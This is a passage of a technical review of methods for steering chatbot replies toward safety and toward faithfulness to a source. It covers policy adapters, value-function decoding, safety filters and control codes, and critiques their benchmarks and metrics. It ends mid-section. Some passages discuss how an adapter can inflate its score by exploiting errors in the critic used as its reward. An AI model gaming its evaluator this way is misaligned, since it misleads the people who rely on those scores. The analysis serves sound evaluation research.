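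The human ratings partly address this objection. In them, the adapter scored slightly below ChatGPT instead of slightly above it, but still closed 0.14 of the 0.17-point gap between Blenderbot and ChatGPT. The paper gives no margins of error. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.7, the standard error of the difference between two averages of 200 ratings each would be about 0.07. On that assumption, the gain over Blenderbot is probably real, and the remaining 0.03-point gap to ChatGPT is too small to distinguish from chance.

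The absolute level of safety is harder to judge. The coherence ratings must run from 1 to 3, since the averages exceed 2. If the safety ratings use the same scale, all five models averaged worse than the midpoint, "somewhat unsafe". That would be a poor result even on DiaSafety's unusually provocative messages.

The adapter also improved coherence, and it scored higher than ChatGPT on this measure. The researchers say that ChatGPT often interrupted the conversation with canned replies about being a language model. But their instructions to raters listed such replies, along with "I don't know", as examples of incoherence. Some of the adapter's lead therefore depends on the researchers' view of what a good refusal looks like. Other raters might prefer a stiff refusal to a natural-sounding reply when a user is in danger.

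The adapter itself could have learned to give evasive replies, and the researchers tested this with a reward that included only safety. The classifier's safety score rose to 0.85, but many replies became bland phrases such as "I'm not sure". UniEval's coherence score was 0.82, compared with 0.90 under the full reward, and its engagingness score was 1.32, compared with 1.91. Including these two quality scores in the reward lowered measured safety by 0.07 points and prevented most of the blandness.

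UniEval was also part of the reward, so its scores have the same weakness as the classifier's. The paper doesn't report UniEval scores for the unsteered Blenderbot on DiaSafety, so we can't use them to tell whether Blenderbot stayed as engaging with the adapter. The human coherence ratings are better evidence that quality didn't decline.

The experiment also lacks an untrained adapter as a control, which Kim and colleagues later used for mathematics. Sharper sampling could therefore explain some of the safety gain, though probably little of it, because Sun and colleagues found that the sampling method had little effect on the safety of Blenderbot's replies.

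### From Wizard of Wikipedia to FaithDial

The faithfulness experiment used two related datasets. One, Wizard of Wikipedia (Dinan et al., 2019), contains conversations between a person who wants to learn about a topic and a "wizard", a second person who can draw on a Wikipedia passage, typically one sentence long. The wizards often ignored the passage. For example, one wizard who had a definition of surfing was asked whether they surf and replied that they absolutely love it, which the definition does not support.

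Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FaithDial*, found unsupported content in 71.4% of the wizards' replies and judged only 20.9% faithful. A model trained to imitate these conversations will learn to make things up. The researchers therefore had the wizards' side rewritten by crowdworkers, who changed 84.7% of the replies. The workers had to remove whatever the passage did not support, paraphrase the passage instead of copying it, and admit ignorance when it did not answer the question. In the rewritten surfing conversation, the wizard explains that it is a bot and cannot surf, then offers a fact from the definition. Three other workers checked 500 of the rewritten replies and found 94.4% faithful.

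The resulting dataset, FaithDial, has 5,649 conversations. Dziri and colleagues also used the labels to train a critic, a classifier that judges whether a reply is faithful to a given passage. They trained it on 14,000 unsupported replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and 20,000 faithful ones, including the rewritten replies. It was correct on 86.5% of similar test examples but only 71.6% of those in BEGIN, a separate benchmark. Because ten workers wrote many of the faithful examples and none of the unsupported ones, the critic may have learned to recognise their style as well as whether the passage supports the reply.

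### Higher faithfulness scores

The IPA researchers used this critic in the reward and tested the adapter on FaithDial's test conversations. The table below combines their results with two from Dziri and colleagues. T5 is a language model from Google. T5-CTRL adds control codes that push it towards the source, and T5 with loss truncation skips the training examples it predicts worst, because these are more often unfaithful.

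| Model | Critic score | Overlap with source | Coherence | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blenderbot | 10.3 | 9.8 | 0.92 | 1.21 |
| Blenderbot with adapter | 76.6 | 80.1 | 0.91 | 1.34 |
| T5, Wizard of Wikipedia | 53.5 | 61.7 | 0.86 | 1.28 |
| T5-CTRL, Wizard of Wikipedia | 54.8 | 65.2 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| T5 with loss truncation, Wizard of Wikipedia | 58.6 | 65.0 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| T5, FaithDial | 95.7 | 59.2 | – | – |
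| T5 with contrastive training, FaithDial | 98.6 | 55.8 | – | – |

The adapter beat all the fine-tuned models that the IPA paper lists, but the paper lists only models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, with all its unsupported replies. It leaves out the models that Dziri and colleagues trained on the corrected conversations. Those score between 94.2 and 98.6 on the critic, well above the adapter's 76.6. (Dziri and colleagues report the share of unfaithful replies, so these figures are 100 minus theirs. The IPA paper describes its score as a probability, so small differences mean little.)

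The critic in the adapter's reward learned from FaithDial's labels, which weakens the argument that the omission is fair because an adapter should not have to compete with models trained on better data. On these figures, a developer who had FaithDial and a model with open weights would have done better to fine-tune, though the adapter has the advantage of leaving the base model unchanged.

Blenderbot was also a very weak starting point. It scored 10.3, far below the 39.9 of a fine-tuned GPT-2, and its replies share hardly any words with the source. The adapter, a dialogue model with a billion parameters, may have supplied most of the content itself. The researchers did not score the adapter on its own, so we can't tell from the results how much the base model contributed.

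### Can the critic's score be trusted?

As in the safety experiment, the model that gave the reward also gave the main score. There are no human ratings of faithfulness to check that score against, but Dziri and colleagues collected some for their own models. For T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, the critic and the human raters roughly agreed: the critic flagged 46.5% of replies, and the raters found hallucination in 55.8%. The gap was wider for T5 trained on FaithDial, where the critic flagged 4.3% and the raters 23.2%. For the version with contrastive training, which learns to tell faithful replies from altered ones, the critic flagged 1.4% and the raters 19.9%.

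So the critic missed most of the errors in replies that resembled its own positive examples. Unlike those models, the adapter was trained directly against the critic, so the critic's score for the adapter could be at least as inflated. The FaithDial-trained models' scores are inflated too, although human raters confirmed that these models were much more faithful than those trained on Wizard of Wikipedia.

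*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the critic with human labels on other data. Agreement (weighted F1) was 0.83 on the part of BEGIN drawn from Wizard of Wikipedia, but 0.49 on dialogue replies written by ChatGPT, slightly worse than guessing. GPT-4 as a judge was more consistent, scoring 0.77 and 0.74. The IPA experiment therefore uses the critic on the kind of data it judges well, but a developer should check the critic before using it as the reward for a controller on a current chatbot.

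### Faithful because copied

The overlap column in the table is also an F1 score. It combines the share of the reply's tokens that appear in the source with the share of the source's tokens that appear in the reply. FaithDial's source passages average about 27 tokens and its replies about 21. At those lengths, the adapter's score of 80.1 would mean that about 19 of the reply's 21 tokens also appear in the source. The number would be about 14 for T5 trained on FaithDial and two or three for the unsteered Blenderbot.

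The two papers interpret this measure in opposite ways. The IPA paper treats higher scores as evidence of faithfulness. Dziri and colleagues use the measure to detect copying, and praise their model with contrastive training for having the lowest overlap in its group and the best critic score. Dziri and colleagues' reading is more convincing, because the FaithDial-trained models show that a reply can be faithful with far less overlap. BERTScore, which measures how similar the reply and source are in meaning, has the same problem, since an exact copy would get the highest possible score. The adapter scored 0.68 on BERTScore, and T5 trained on FaithDial scored 0.41.

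Copying makes it likely that faithfulness really increased, since a passage supports whatever a reply repeats from it word for word. But a copied reply may not answer the person. In a sample of 45 FaithDial conversations, 48% contained something that the passage couldn't answer, and a wizard who recites the passage at that point is being faithful but evasive.

The IPA researchers noticed that when they rewarded the adapter with the critic's score alone, the score rose to 85.3 and the replies were often exact copies. Adding coherence and engagingness to the reward lowered the critic's score to 76.6 but raised coherence from 0.84 to 0.91 and engagingness from 1.01 to 1.34. They conclude that the full reward keeps replies natural. It evidently helped, but they don't report the overlap for the critic-only adapter, and the full-reward adapter's overlap of 80.1 is still the highest of any model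 they tested.

With the adapter, the UniEval score for coherence fell only from 0.92 to 0.91, and the score for engagingness rose from 1.21 to 1.34. But UniEval doesn't seem to detect the damage that copying does to a conversation. It gave T5-CTRL and T5 with loss truncation identical scores, 0.83 for coherence and 1.21 for engagingness. Human raters in the FaithDial study scored the same two models on a four-point scale for cooperativeness, which is how well a reply follows on from the previous turn and helps the other person, and for engagingness. They gave T5-CTRL 1.97 and 1.33, and T5 with loss truncation 2.87 and 1.83. (They rated only replies that they had judged faithful.) The adapter copies more than either model, and UniEval was part of its reward, so human ratings are still needed to check whether conversation quality held up.

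### Later work

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun of either dialogue experiment with a current base model. Some newer studies are relevant to the weaknesses of the originals, one of which was copying the source text. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, found that more recent chat models still tend to do this. Replies were more faithful but duller when the models always chose the most likely token than when they sampled randomly.

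Their own method combines a model's predictions with and without the source, and requires no training. On FaithDial, it raised one judge's faithfulness score for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 86.9 to 90.8 and increased diversity from 31.4 to 35.6, with almost no change in coherence. An older method that pushes the model towards the source reached 90.4, but diversity fell to 29.2 and coherence dropped 4.5 points. These are automatic scores, but they suggest that developers can improve faithfulness without making replies more repetitive.

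Scores in the same experiments depended heavily on the judge. The unmodified Llama 2 model scored 86.9 with that judge but only 28.5 with another, apparently the FaithDial critic. An adapter's score of 76.6 from the critic therefore doesn't show that 77% of its replies are faithful, and it can't be compared with scores from a different judge.

The definition of faithfulness varies between tests. *FaithDial* requires the passage to support the reply. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) evaluates on FaithDial, but its judge, a Claude model, also accepts facts from earlier in the conversation. If a user says that sharks are common in the Gulf of Mexico and the chatbot repeats it, the reply could pass the newer test but fail the original.

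Better critics are now available. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter detector that labels a text as faithful or not and explains its decision. The paper reports that the detector outperforms GPT-5.2 and o3 across 12 tasks. If a developer trained an adapter with one critic and evaluated it with an unrelated one, the adapter could no longer raise its score simply by exploiting the training critic's errors.

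Even with a better critic, researchers would still need to measure usefulness. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question is 100% faithful. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini not to make anything up, its faithfulness became nearly perfect on the same tests where it stopped finding the answers. The IPA researchers took a sensible precaution against this by using several scores in the reward, but they did not test whether the adapter's replies answered the questions.

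The main gap in the safety evidence is conversation length. DiaSafety contains only single messages and replies, whereas *SafeDialBench* (2025) tests models over several turns in which the user tries to manipulate them into unsafe answers. An adapter that responds safely to one provocative message might still respond unsafely after several.

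## How can a value function steer a reply while it is being written?

A value function takes a partly written reply and predicts the reward that the finished reply will earn. A program can use these predictions to make some tokens more likely, to block others, or to choose among several continuations. A value function produces a separate number that an operator can weight or compare with a threshold, whereas a policy adapter holds similar information only implicitly, in its token probabilities. In dialogue experiments, value functions worked best for choosing among blocks of text. Choosing the best of several complete replies worked as well or better, but it takes longer and often needs many more samples.

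### Learning to predict the final reward

Controlled Decoding defines the value of an unfinished reply as the average reward over all the ways the base model might finish it. Mudgal and colleagues train a small language model to estimate this average and compare two ways to train it.

One way to train the value function comes from an earlier method called FUDGE. The base model writes complete replies, a judge scores each one, and the value function learns to predict the final score from every point in the reply, so nobody has to label half-written replies. Suppose ten training replies begin with the same words, and four score 1 while six score 0. The prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, 0.4. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, this training reaches the same solution as training on the true values, provided the replies come from the base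 model.

Their own variant, CD-Q, uses the reward as its target only at the end of a reply. Before that, the target is the average of the value function's estimates for every possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. If the only two possible next tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and values 0.2 and 0.9, the target is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. Over many rounds of training, information about the reward spreads from the ends of replies back to their beginnings. CD-Q can learn from replies that the base model did not write, though it needs the base model's probabilities to compute the averages. When the researchers used both kinds of value function to predict the length of complete replies, FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's.

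### Re-weighting single tokens

The most direct use of the estimates is to multiply each token's probability by an exponential of its value:

p_steered(x) = p_base(x) × exp(λ × V(x)) / Z

Here V(x) is the estimated value of the reply once token x is added, Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, and λ is the weight on value. It does the same job as 1/β in the KL-regularised optimum. With λ at 2, the two tokens above change as follows:

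| Next token | Base | Value | Base × exp(2 × value) | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.37 |
| Safe | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.81 | 0.63 |

The safe token becomes the more likely one, and the average value rises from 0.41 to 0.64. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.24. Increasing the weight to 5 raises the safe token's probability to 0.93 and the average value to 0.85, but it also raises the divergence to 0.91. The first gain of 0.23 in value added 0.24 to the divergence, while the next gain of 0.21 added another 0.67. Researchers compare steering methods by plotting reward against KL divergence, and the better method achieves a higher reward at the same divergence.

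Only differences between values matter in this rule. If the value function rates both tokens 0.1 too high, the steered probabilities stay the same.

*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) scores single tokens without predicting how the reply will end. Its reward model is a language model, and the reward of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities that this model gives to the reply's tokens. Training uses pairs of complete replies, with the better one labeled, and adjusts the model until the better reply has the higher sum. To steer a reply, the program raises the reward model's next-token probabilities to a power that sets the strength of the steering, then multiplies the base model's probabilities by the result.

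GenARM uses the same product as a policy adapter, but its reward model is trained without the base model, so an operator can pair one reward model with several base models. However, a token's score cannot reflect how a particular base model tends to continue after it. Unlike a GenARM reward model, a value function trained on a base model's replies can learn to rate a polite opening low if that model often follows it with bad advice.

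### Choosing among blocks or whole replies

The simplest alternative is best-of-K sampling, in which the base model writes K complete replies, the judge scores them, and the program sends the best one. This needs no value function to predict how a half-written reply will end, because the judge scores only finished replies. However, the user sees nothing until the replies are complete, and a high reward may require a very large K.

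Mudgal and colleagues also tested a version of Controlled Decoding that lies between the two. The base model writes K continuations of M tokens each, the value function scores them, and the program keeps the best and discards the rest. It then repeats the process from the end of the chosen block until the reply is complete. With K at 4 and M at 32, for example, the program picks one of four passages of about 25 words, then one of four ways to go on. The user can start reading after the first block. (Tree-search controllers, which some researchers use for faithfulness, look further ahead before choosing.)

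Sampling more candidates moves the replies further from the base model's usual ones. For best-of-K, the KL divergence is at most

ln K − (K − 1)/K

and for the block version it is at most this amount multiplied by the number of blocks. Choosing among 50 complete replies gives a limit of 2.93. Choosing among 6 candidates gives a limit of 0.96 per block, or 2.88 for a reply of three blocks. So the two methods can select about equally hard, even though the block version generates about as much text as 6 replies instead of 50.

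### The dialogue experiments

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as the base model and trained the value functions from the same model. In the first experiment, on conversations from Reddit, the reward depended only on the length of the reply, which a program can measure without error. The block version of CD-Q with 6 candidates reached almost the same length and KL divergence as best-of-K with 50. Re-weighting single tokens did worse than both, but gave a better trade-off between length and KL divergence than fine-tuning with DPO, a method that trains a model directly on preferences between pairs of replies.

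The second experiment is more relevant to safety. The researchers trained a reward model on human preferences for helpful and harmless replies, and used a larger model, PaLM 2-L, to judge whether the steered reply or the base model's reply was better. This time, re-weighting single tokens brought little improvement over fine-tuning. The block version did much better but didn't match best-of-K. With 32 candidates, it won about 70% of comparisons.

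The value function's accuracy probably explains much of this gap. Mudgal and colleagues tested how often the reward model and the value functions picked the human-preferred reply in 1,500 pairs of complete replies. The reward model was right 70.9% of the time, CD-Q 63.1% and FUDGE 62.9%, against 50% for guessing. Best-of-K uses the reward model itself, while the steering methods use less accurate approximations of it. The researchers suspect that noisy training data lowered the value functions' accuracy. They add that doing well on this test is necessary but not sufficient for good steering, since it covers only finished replies.

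These results are also weaker evidence about safety than the experiment's name suggests. The researchers asked the judge which reply was more helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware and humble, but didn't mention harm. Steering for the combined reward made replies longer, and when the researchers added a penalty to keep the length constant, the win rate fell. Mudgal and colleagues themselves report that such techniques have inconsistent effects on safety and advise "extreme caution" in applying them.

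The other experiments concern the computation each method needs. With equal numbers of candidates (4, 8 or 16), the block version beat a DPO-trained model with best-of-K on reply length. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the block version and best-of-K tied when each was applied to a DPO-trained model with 4 candidates. The main reasons to use the block version in dialogue are therefore shorter waiting times and, when the value function is accurate, high rewards with fewer samples.

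A value function can also work with a model other than the one it was trained on. Mudgal and colleagues used theirs with a different PaLM 2 model without retraining, and it again performed about as well as best-of-K. As with a policy adapter trained on a stand-in model, this may work because the two models, which belong to the same family, continue most replies in similar ways.

### Blocking tokens below a threshold

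Re-weighting changes the probabilities at every step, even in a reply that would have been safe anyway. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) propose a method that intervenes only when the estimated value, the probability that the reply will end up safe, falls too low. The program draws a token from the base model as usual and keeps it if the value is at least a threshold c. Otherwise it draws another 39 candidates and takes the first one that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest value.

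In the two-token example, a threshold of 0.5 blocks the unsafe token, so the program always writes the safe one. A threshold of 0.1 blocks neither token and leaves their probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3. Tokens that pass keep their relative probabilities, so this is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that excludes every token below the threshold.

If the values are exact and some token always passes, Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering never makes the expected safety of replies to any prompt worse. Removing the lowest numbers from an average can only raise it. They also limit how often the filter disturbs a reply that would have been safe. Take a prompt to which the base model replies safely 90% of the time, so that the odds of an unsafe reply are 1 to 9. For the value to fall to 0.5, the odds have to reach 1 to 1, a ninefold increase. Among replies that do end safely,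 the ratio of the current odds to the starting odds is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present one. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the ratio, which starts at 1 and is never negative, reaches 9 with a probability of at most 1/9. So a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 11% of the safe replies to this prompt. In general,

share of safe replies disturbed ≤ c/(1 − c) × average of (1 − p)/p

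where p is the base model's probability of replying safely to a prompt, and the average is over the prompts that led to safe replies. The limit is useful for prompts that rarely cause trouble. For a prompt with p at 0.5, the same threshold gives a limit of 100%, which is no limit at all.

Nobody knows the exact values, so the researchers add a calibration step that works with estimates. They let the base model answer about 1,000 held-out prompts, keep the safe replies and record the lowest estimated value in each. They then choose the highest threshold that would have interfered with no more than roughly a target share α of these replies. With 860 safe replies and α at 5%, at most 42 replies may have a lowest value that falls below the threshold.

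This second guarantee holds however bad the estimates are. It assumes only that future safe replies are statistically similar to the safe replies used for calibration, so it can fail if users start asking different kinds of questions or if the operator changes the base model. It also limits only unnecessary interventions, and doesn't guarantee that replies become safer when the values are estimated.

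### The price of the extra safety

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on three small open-weight models with prompts from three safety datasets. The value function was a small network that read the base model's internal activations. They trained it on 5,000 prompts per dataset, with 16 or 24 sampled replies to each. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both to label the training replies as safe or unsafe and to judge the results.

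The table shows how safety, helpfulness and the share of unchanged replies varied with α. All figures are percentages. Without steering, 84% of replies were safe on HH-RLHF and 86% on BeaverTails.

| Dataset | Target α | Safe | Helpful | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 5 | 83.0 | 50.0 | 83.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 25 | 89.5 | 47.5 | 63.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 45 | 93.5 | 45.0 | 44.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 65 | 96.0 | 43.0 | 31.4 |
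| HH-RLHF | 85 | 96.0 | 42.0 | 12.8 |
| BeaverTails | 5 | 86.5 | 57.0 | 85.2 |
| BeaverTails | 25 | 85.5 | 55.5 | 69.2 |
| BeaverTails | 45 | 90.0 | 56.0 | 48.2 |
| BeaverTails | 65 | 92.5 | 51.0 | 31.0 |
| BeaverTails | 85 | 95.0 | 47.0 | 15.0 |

With the strictest limit on unnecessary interventions, safety did not measurably improve (the standard errors for safety are between 1 and 3 points), even though the filter changed 17% of replies on HH-RLHF. If it changed 5% of the safe replies, most of the replies it changed must have been unsafe, yet the share of safe replies stayed the same. This can happen because a low threshold blocks a token only when an unsafe ending is almost certain, so a reply that is merely likely to end unsafely still passes.

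Substantial safety gains required far more intervention. On HH-RLHF, an α of 45% raised the share of safe replies by 9.5 points. Because the actual rate of unnecessary interventions closely followed the target, the filter must have altered about 38 already safe replies in every 100 replies overall, or four for each additional safe reply. The limit on unnecessary interventions is sound, but operators have to set it high to get this safety gain.

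Among replies that were safe without steering, Einbinder and colleagues found no significant loss of safety or helpfulness with their filter, while the re-weighting methods they compared it with did worse on both. Those methods, including Controlled Decoding, also changed every reply. At similar levels of safety, the filter's replies were much closer to the base model's. The filter balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the other methods or somewhat better, except on the third dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, where it had no advantage.

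The fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret because the judge was told to count any reply that complied with the request as helpful, even if the request was for help with a crime, and every moral refusal as unhelpful. Some of the drop from 50% to 42% on HH-RLHF therefore comes from refusals that a safety controller should produce, but the figures don't separate these from over-refusals.

Steering can also make a safe reply unsafe, and the paper gives three examples. In one, a user asks how to make a Molotov cocktail. The unsteered model declines and suggests learning about the term's history instead. The steered reply begins with the same refusal, changes one word, and then starts to describe what the device consists of. After the filter replaces a token, the base model writes a new continuation, which can be worse than the original. This could happen even if the value estimates were perfect,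 because a value of 0.8 still means a 20% chance of an unsafe ending.

### Switching between models

A value function can also decide which of several models writes the next token. *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) starts from existing chat models tuned for different purposes. At each step, every model proposes ten candidates for the next token. For each candidate, the program estimates the reward the reply would earn if the model that proposed it finished the reply, then subtracts a KL penalty. It adds the highest-scoring token to the reply, and all the models continue from there.

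Chakraborty and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best possible one. The limit depends mainly on how much the desired reward differs from the one that the most suitable model was tuned for. The proof assumes that the program has the exact expected rewards. It also implies that switching between models cannot help much if none of them suits the task.

The researchers tested four pairings of models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on a general dialogue dataset, and three of those pairings on HH-RLHF as well. GPT-4 compared the replies on 300 prompts. On HH-RLHF, Collab won or tied against the individual models, which also used value-based steering, in 57% to 72% of comparisons. Against the best of several complete replies, the rates were 50%, 74% and 65%. On the general dialogue dataset, they ranged from 61% to 69%.

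Counting ties as successes inflates these figures. If two methods were equally good and tied on a fifth of the prompts, each would win or tie 60% of the time. Where the rate was 50%, Collab lost half of the comparisons, so it can't have won more often than it lost. The higher rates probably reflect better replies, but GPT-4 rated harmlessness together with relevance, accuracy and helpfulness, so the effect on safety alone is unknown. The models also have to differ, since switching between two similar ones gave poor results. The method takes a lot of computation because two models with ten proposals each require twenty estimates for every token.

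### When the estimates are wrong

All these methods depend on predictions about text that doesn't exist yet. Einbinder and colleagues measured how good their predictions were at different points in a reply. They averaged the estimates over each quarter of the reply and counted an average below 0.5 as a prediction that the reply was unsafe.

| Dataset | Unsafe replies caught, first quarter | Unsafe replies caught, last quarter | Calibration error, first quarter |
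|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70% | 69% | 0.13 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 78% | 76% | 0.18 |
| BeaverTails | 53% | 59% | 0.16 |

Overall accuracy, between 91% and 95%, overstates how well the estimator works. On BeaverTails, for example, labeling every reply safe would be right about 88% of the time, and the estimator missed almost half of the unsafe replies when it had seen only the first quarter of each reply. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency, so a group of replies with a predicted safety of 0.8 might be safe 65% or 95% of the time. An error of this size invalidates the limit based on exact values, so the calibration step is needed.

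More surprisingly, the estimates were about as good in the first quarter of a reply as in the last, possibly because the prompt and the first few words already show whether the model will comply with a harmful request. Estimating from an unfinished reply therefore doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, at least for these models and prompts.

An estimator could do well at telling safe replies from unsafe ones across many different prompts just by recognising dangerous prompts, so a good score on this test would be less reassuring than it looks. To steer, the estimator has to tell apart the possible next tokens within one reply, which the test does not measure. The training may even make this harder, because Einbinder and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the score between neighbouring tokens. The penalty makes the estimates steadier, but it also discourages the sudden drop that should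 mark a bad token.

Small errors in the value estimates don't affect filtering, but it fails completely when an error crosses the threshold, whereas re-weighting gets gradually worse as errors grow. Suppose errors of 0.1 move the values in the two-token example from 0.2 and 0.9 to 0.3 and 0.8. Re-weighting with λ = 2 now gives the safe token a probability of 0.54 instead of 0.63, while a filter with a threshold of 0.5 still blocks the unsafe token. But if the estimator rates the unsafe token at 0.6 and the safe one correctly at 0.9, the filter lets both through and leaves the unsafe token's probability at 0.7, while re-weighting still raises the safe token's probability from 0.3 to 0.44. Einbinder and colleagues prove that errors of up to η can shift at most tanh(λη/2) of the probability under re-weighting. With errors of 0.1, that limit is 0.10 at λ = 2 and 0.46 at λ = 10.

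The researchers also added random noise to the estimates during generation. On HH-RLHF, the share of safe replies with the filter was 93.5% without noise and 94.5% with the most noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the share fell from 93.5% to 87.5%. The filter produced more safe replies than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, which the researchers take as support for their theory.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears from the count, because Controlled Decoding ran with λ at only 0.2. In the two-token example, that weight raises the safe token's probability from 0.3 to 0.33. Steering this weak has little effect with or without noise, and Controlled Decoding's scores hardly moved. The noise was also random at every token, so errors at one step were independent of errors at the next. A trained estimator is more likely to repeat the same mistake, for example by rating any reply that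 opens with a disclaimer as safe. In all three of the printed cases where steering made a safe reply unsafe, the steered reply contained such a disclaimer before it became unsafe.

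## Which other controllers keep replies faithful to a source?

Besides policy adapters, researchers have tried three main designs. One adds labels to the model's input that call for a supported reply, one trains a module to choose which sentences the model reads, and one uses an error detector to search through possible replies. Only the search leaves the generator (the model that writes the reply) frozen. These designs date from 2020 to 2023 and use models that are now outdated, but human raters assessed all three, which nobody did for the faithfulness adapter. Newer work on trained controllers mostly deals with single questions. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a controller for a frozen dialogue model and then measured whether its replies stayed faithful to supplied documents.

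### Control codes and resampling

In Wizard of Wikipedia, the dataset that FaithDial later corrected, the human wizards often chat instead of reporting what their passage says. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, found a first-person pronoun such as "I" in 44% of the training replies, and a classifier judged that only 23% followed from the passage. Training on the good replies alone would have wasted most of the data, so the researchers kept everything and labelled each reply in three ways:

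- **Objective voice:** whether the reply avoids first-person singular pronouns.
- **Lexical precision:** what share of the reply's words also occur in the passage, sorted into high, medium and low.
- **Entailment:** whether a classifier judges that the passage implies the reply.

The method puts these labels, called control codes, before the passage and the conversation, and fine-tunes GPT-2 or T5 to predict the human reply. When generating a reply, it always supplies the codes for objective voice, high precision and entailment. Quark later used labels similarly, but on the model's own replies instead of human ones. Control-code training uses no reinforcement learning, and it changes the generator's weights.

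Rashkin and colleagues also tried resampling, which requires no training and would work with a frozen model. The program draws a reply, checks it against the three measures and draws again if it fails, stopping after ten draws. Resampling helps little if the model rarely writes a passing reply. With a 10% chance per draw, all ten draws fail 35% of the time. If control codes raise the chance to 50%, all ten fail about 0.1% of the time.

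In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether curry is a spice or a dish, and the passage calls it an umbrella term for a number of Indian dishes. T5 without codes replied that curry is a spice, then contradicted itself by giving the passage's definition. With the codes, it gave only the definition.

Three people rated 100 replies from each model on scales from 1 to 5. The classifier's figures in the table cover all test conversations on topics that also appear in the training data.

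| T5 with | Entailed (classifier) | Faithfulness (human) | Objectivity (human) | Relevance (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no control | 45.1% | 3.66 | 2.82 | 4.84 |
| resampling | 74.7% | 4.14 | 3.82 | 4.77 |
| control codes | 89.0% | 4.64 | 4.53 | 4.66 |
| both | 94.0% | 4.42 | 4.30 | 4.82 |

The codes made replies much more faithful but slightly less relevant. When a user with poor balance marvelled at someone's unicycling, GPT-2 with codes answered that people also use unicycles for activities similar to mountain biking. The reply came straight from the passage but hardly responded to the user's remark.

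In the last row of the table, adding resampling to the codes raised the classifier's figure by 5 points but lowered human-rated faithfulness from 4.64 to 4.42, a significant difference by the researchers' own test. They describe the two faithfulness levels as nearly the same and stress the gain in relevance. With 100 replies per model, the drop may be partly luck, but we should also expect a drop if the program keeps drawing replies until the classifier accepts one, because the classifier will accept some unfaithful replies by mistake.

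Two more results call for caution. The dodecaDialogue model, trained on many dialogue tasks without any of these controls, already scored 4.37 for faithfulness. And T5-CTRL, which uses this design, scored barely better than plain T5 on the FaithDial critic.

### Choosing what the generator reads

Rashkin and colleagues gave the model the passage that the wizard had used, but a deployed chatbot has to find the passage first. In *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation with Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained a module to choose from text that a search has already retrieved. In Wizard of Wikipedia, each conversation comes with about 61 retrieved sentences, or 1,626 tokens on average, but GPT-2 could process only 1,024. Cutting the text to fit removed the right sentence in 53% of the test examples.

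KnowledGPT uses BERT, a Google model that turns text into vectors, to read each source sentence together with the conversation. A selector gives each sentence a probability and picks the one with the highest. It can then add a second sentence or stop. GPT-2 writes the reply from the conversation and the selected sentence or sentences.

Training starts without human labels. The program ranks the sentences by how many words they share with the human reply and treats the top of the ranking as correct. After 1,000 steps, training switches to reinforcement learning. The selector samples a sentence, GPT-2 writes a reply from it, and the reward is the word overlap (F1) between this reply and the human one, minus the average for the batch. If a sentence leads to an overlap of 0.30 when the average is 0.20, the selector becomes more likely to pick it in similar conversations. Meanwhile, the program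 fine-tunes GPT-2, at first on the sentences from the ranking and then increasingly on the selector's own choices.

In the paper's ablations, the researchers left out one part of the training at a time, which lets us separate each part's contribution. The scores show the percentage overlap with the human reply. The last column gives scores on a second dataset, in which people discuss films.

| Version | Familiar topics | New topics | Films |
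|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with the text cut to fit | 18.7 | 18.3 | 10.8 |
| Selector trained on the ranking only | 20.4 | 19.5 | 11.7 |
| Reinforcement learning for the selector, GPT-2 then fixed | 21.2 | 20.3 | 12.4 |
| Reinforcement learning and further training of GPT-2 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 13.5 |

The third version comes closest to steering a frozen model, because GPT-2 stays fixed after its first round of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added 0.7 or 0.8 points in this version. The selector had already gained more than that over truncated text by imitating a simple ranking.

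The effect is larger in the human ratings. Three native speakers rated 300 examples from each test set on a scale of 0 to 2. For relevance to the knowledge, the full system scored 1.71 on familiar topics, compared with 1.22 for GPT-2 with truncated text. The scores were 1.68 and 1.20 on new topics, and 1.50 and 1.06 on films. Coherence with the conversation improved less, for example from 1.54 to 1.67 on familiar topics.

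None of this measures faithfulness directly. A reply can be relevant to a passage and still add something to it, and the reward may even encourage that, because it favors replies that resemble the wizards', most of which contain unsupported content. A generator also doesn't help the user if it faithfully reports the wrong sentence, and the selector picked the wizard's sentence only 28.0% of the time on familiar topics and 25.4% on new ones. Those rates are still far better than the roughly 2% expected from guessing, and several sentences may suit a given turn.

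### Searching with an error detector

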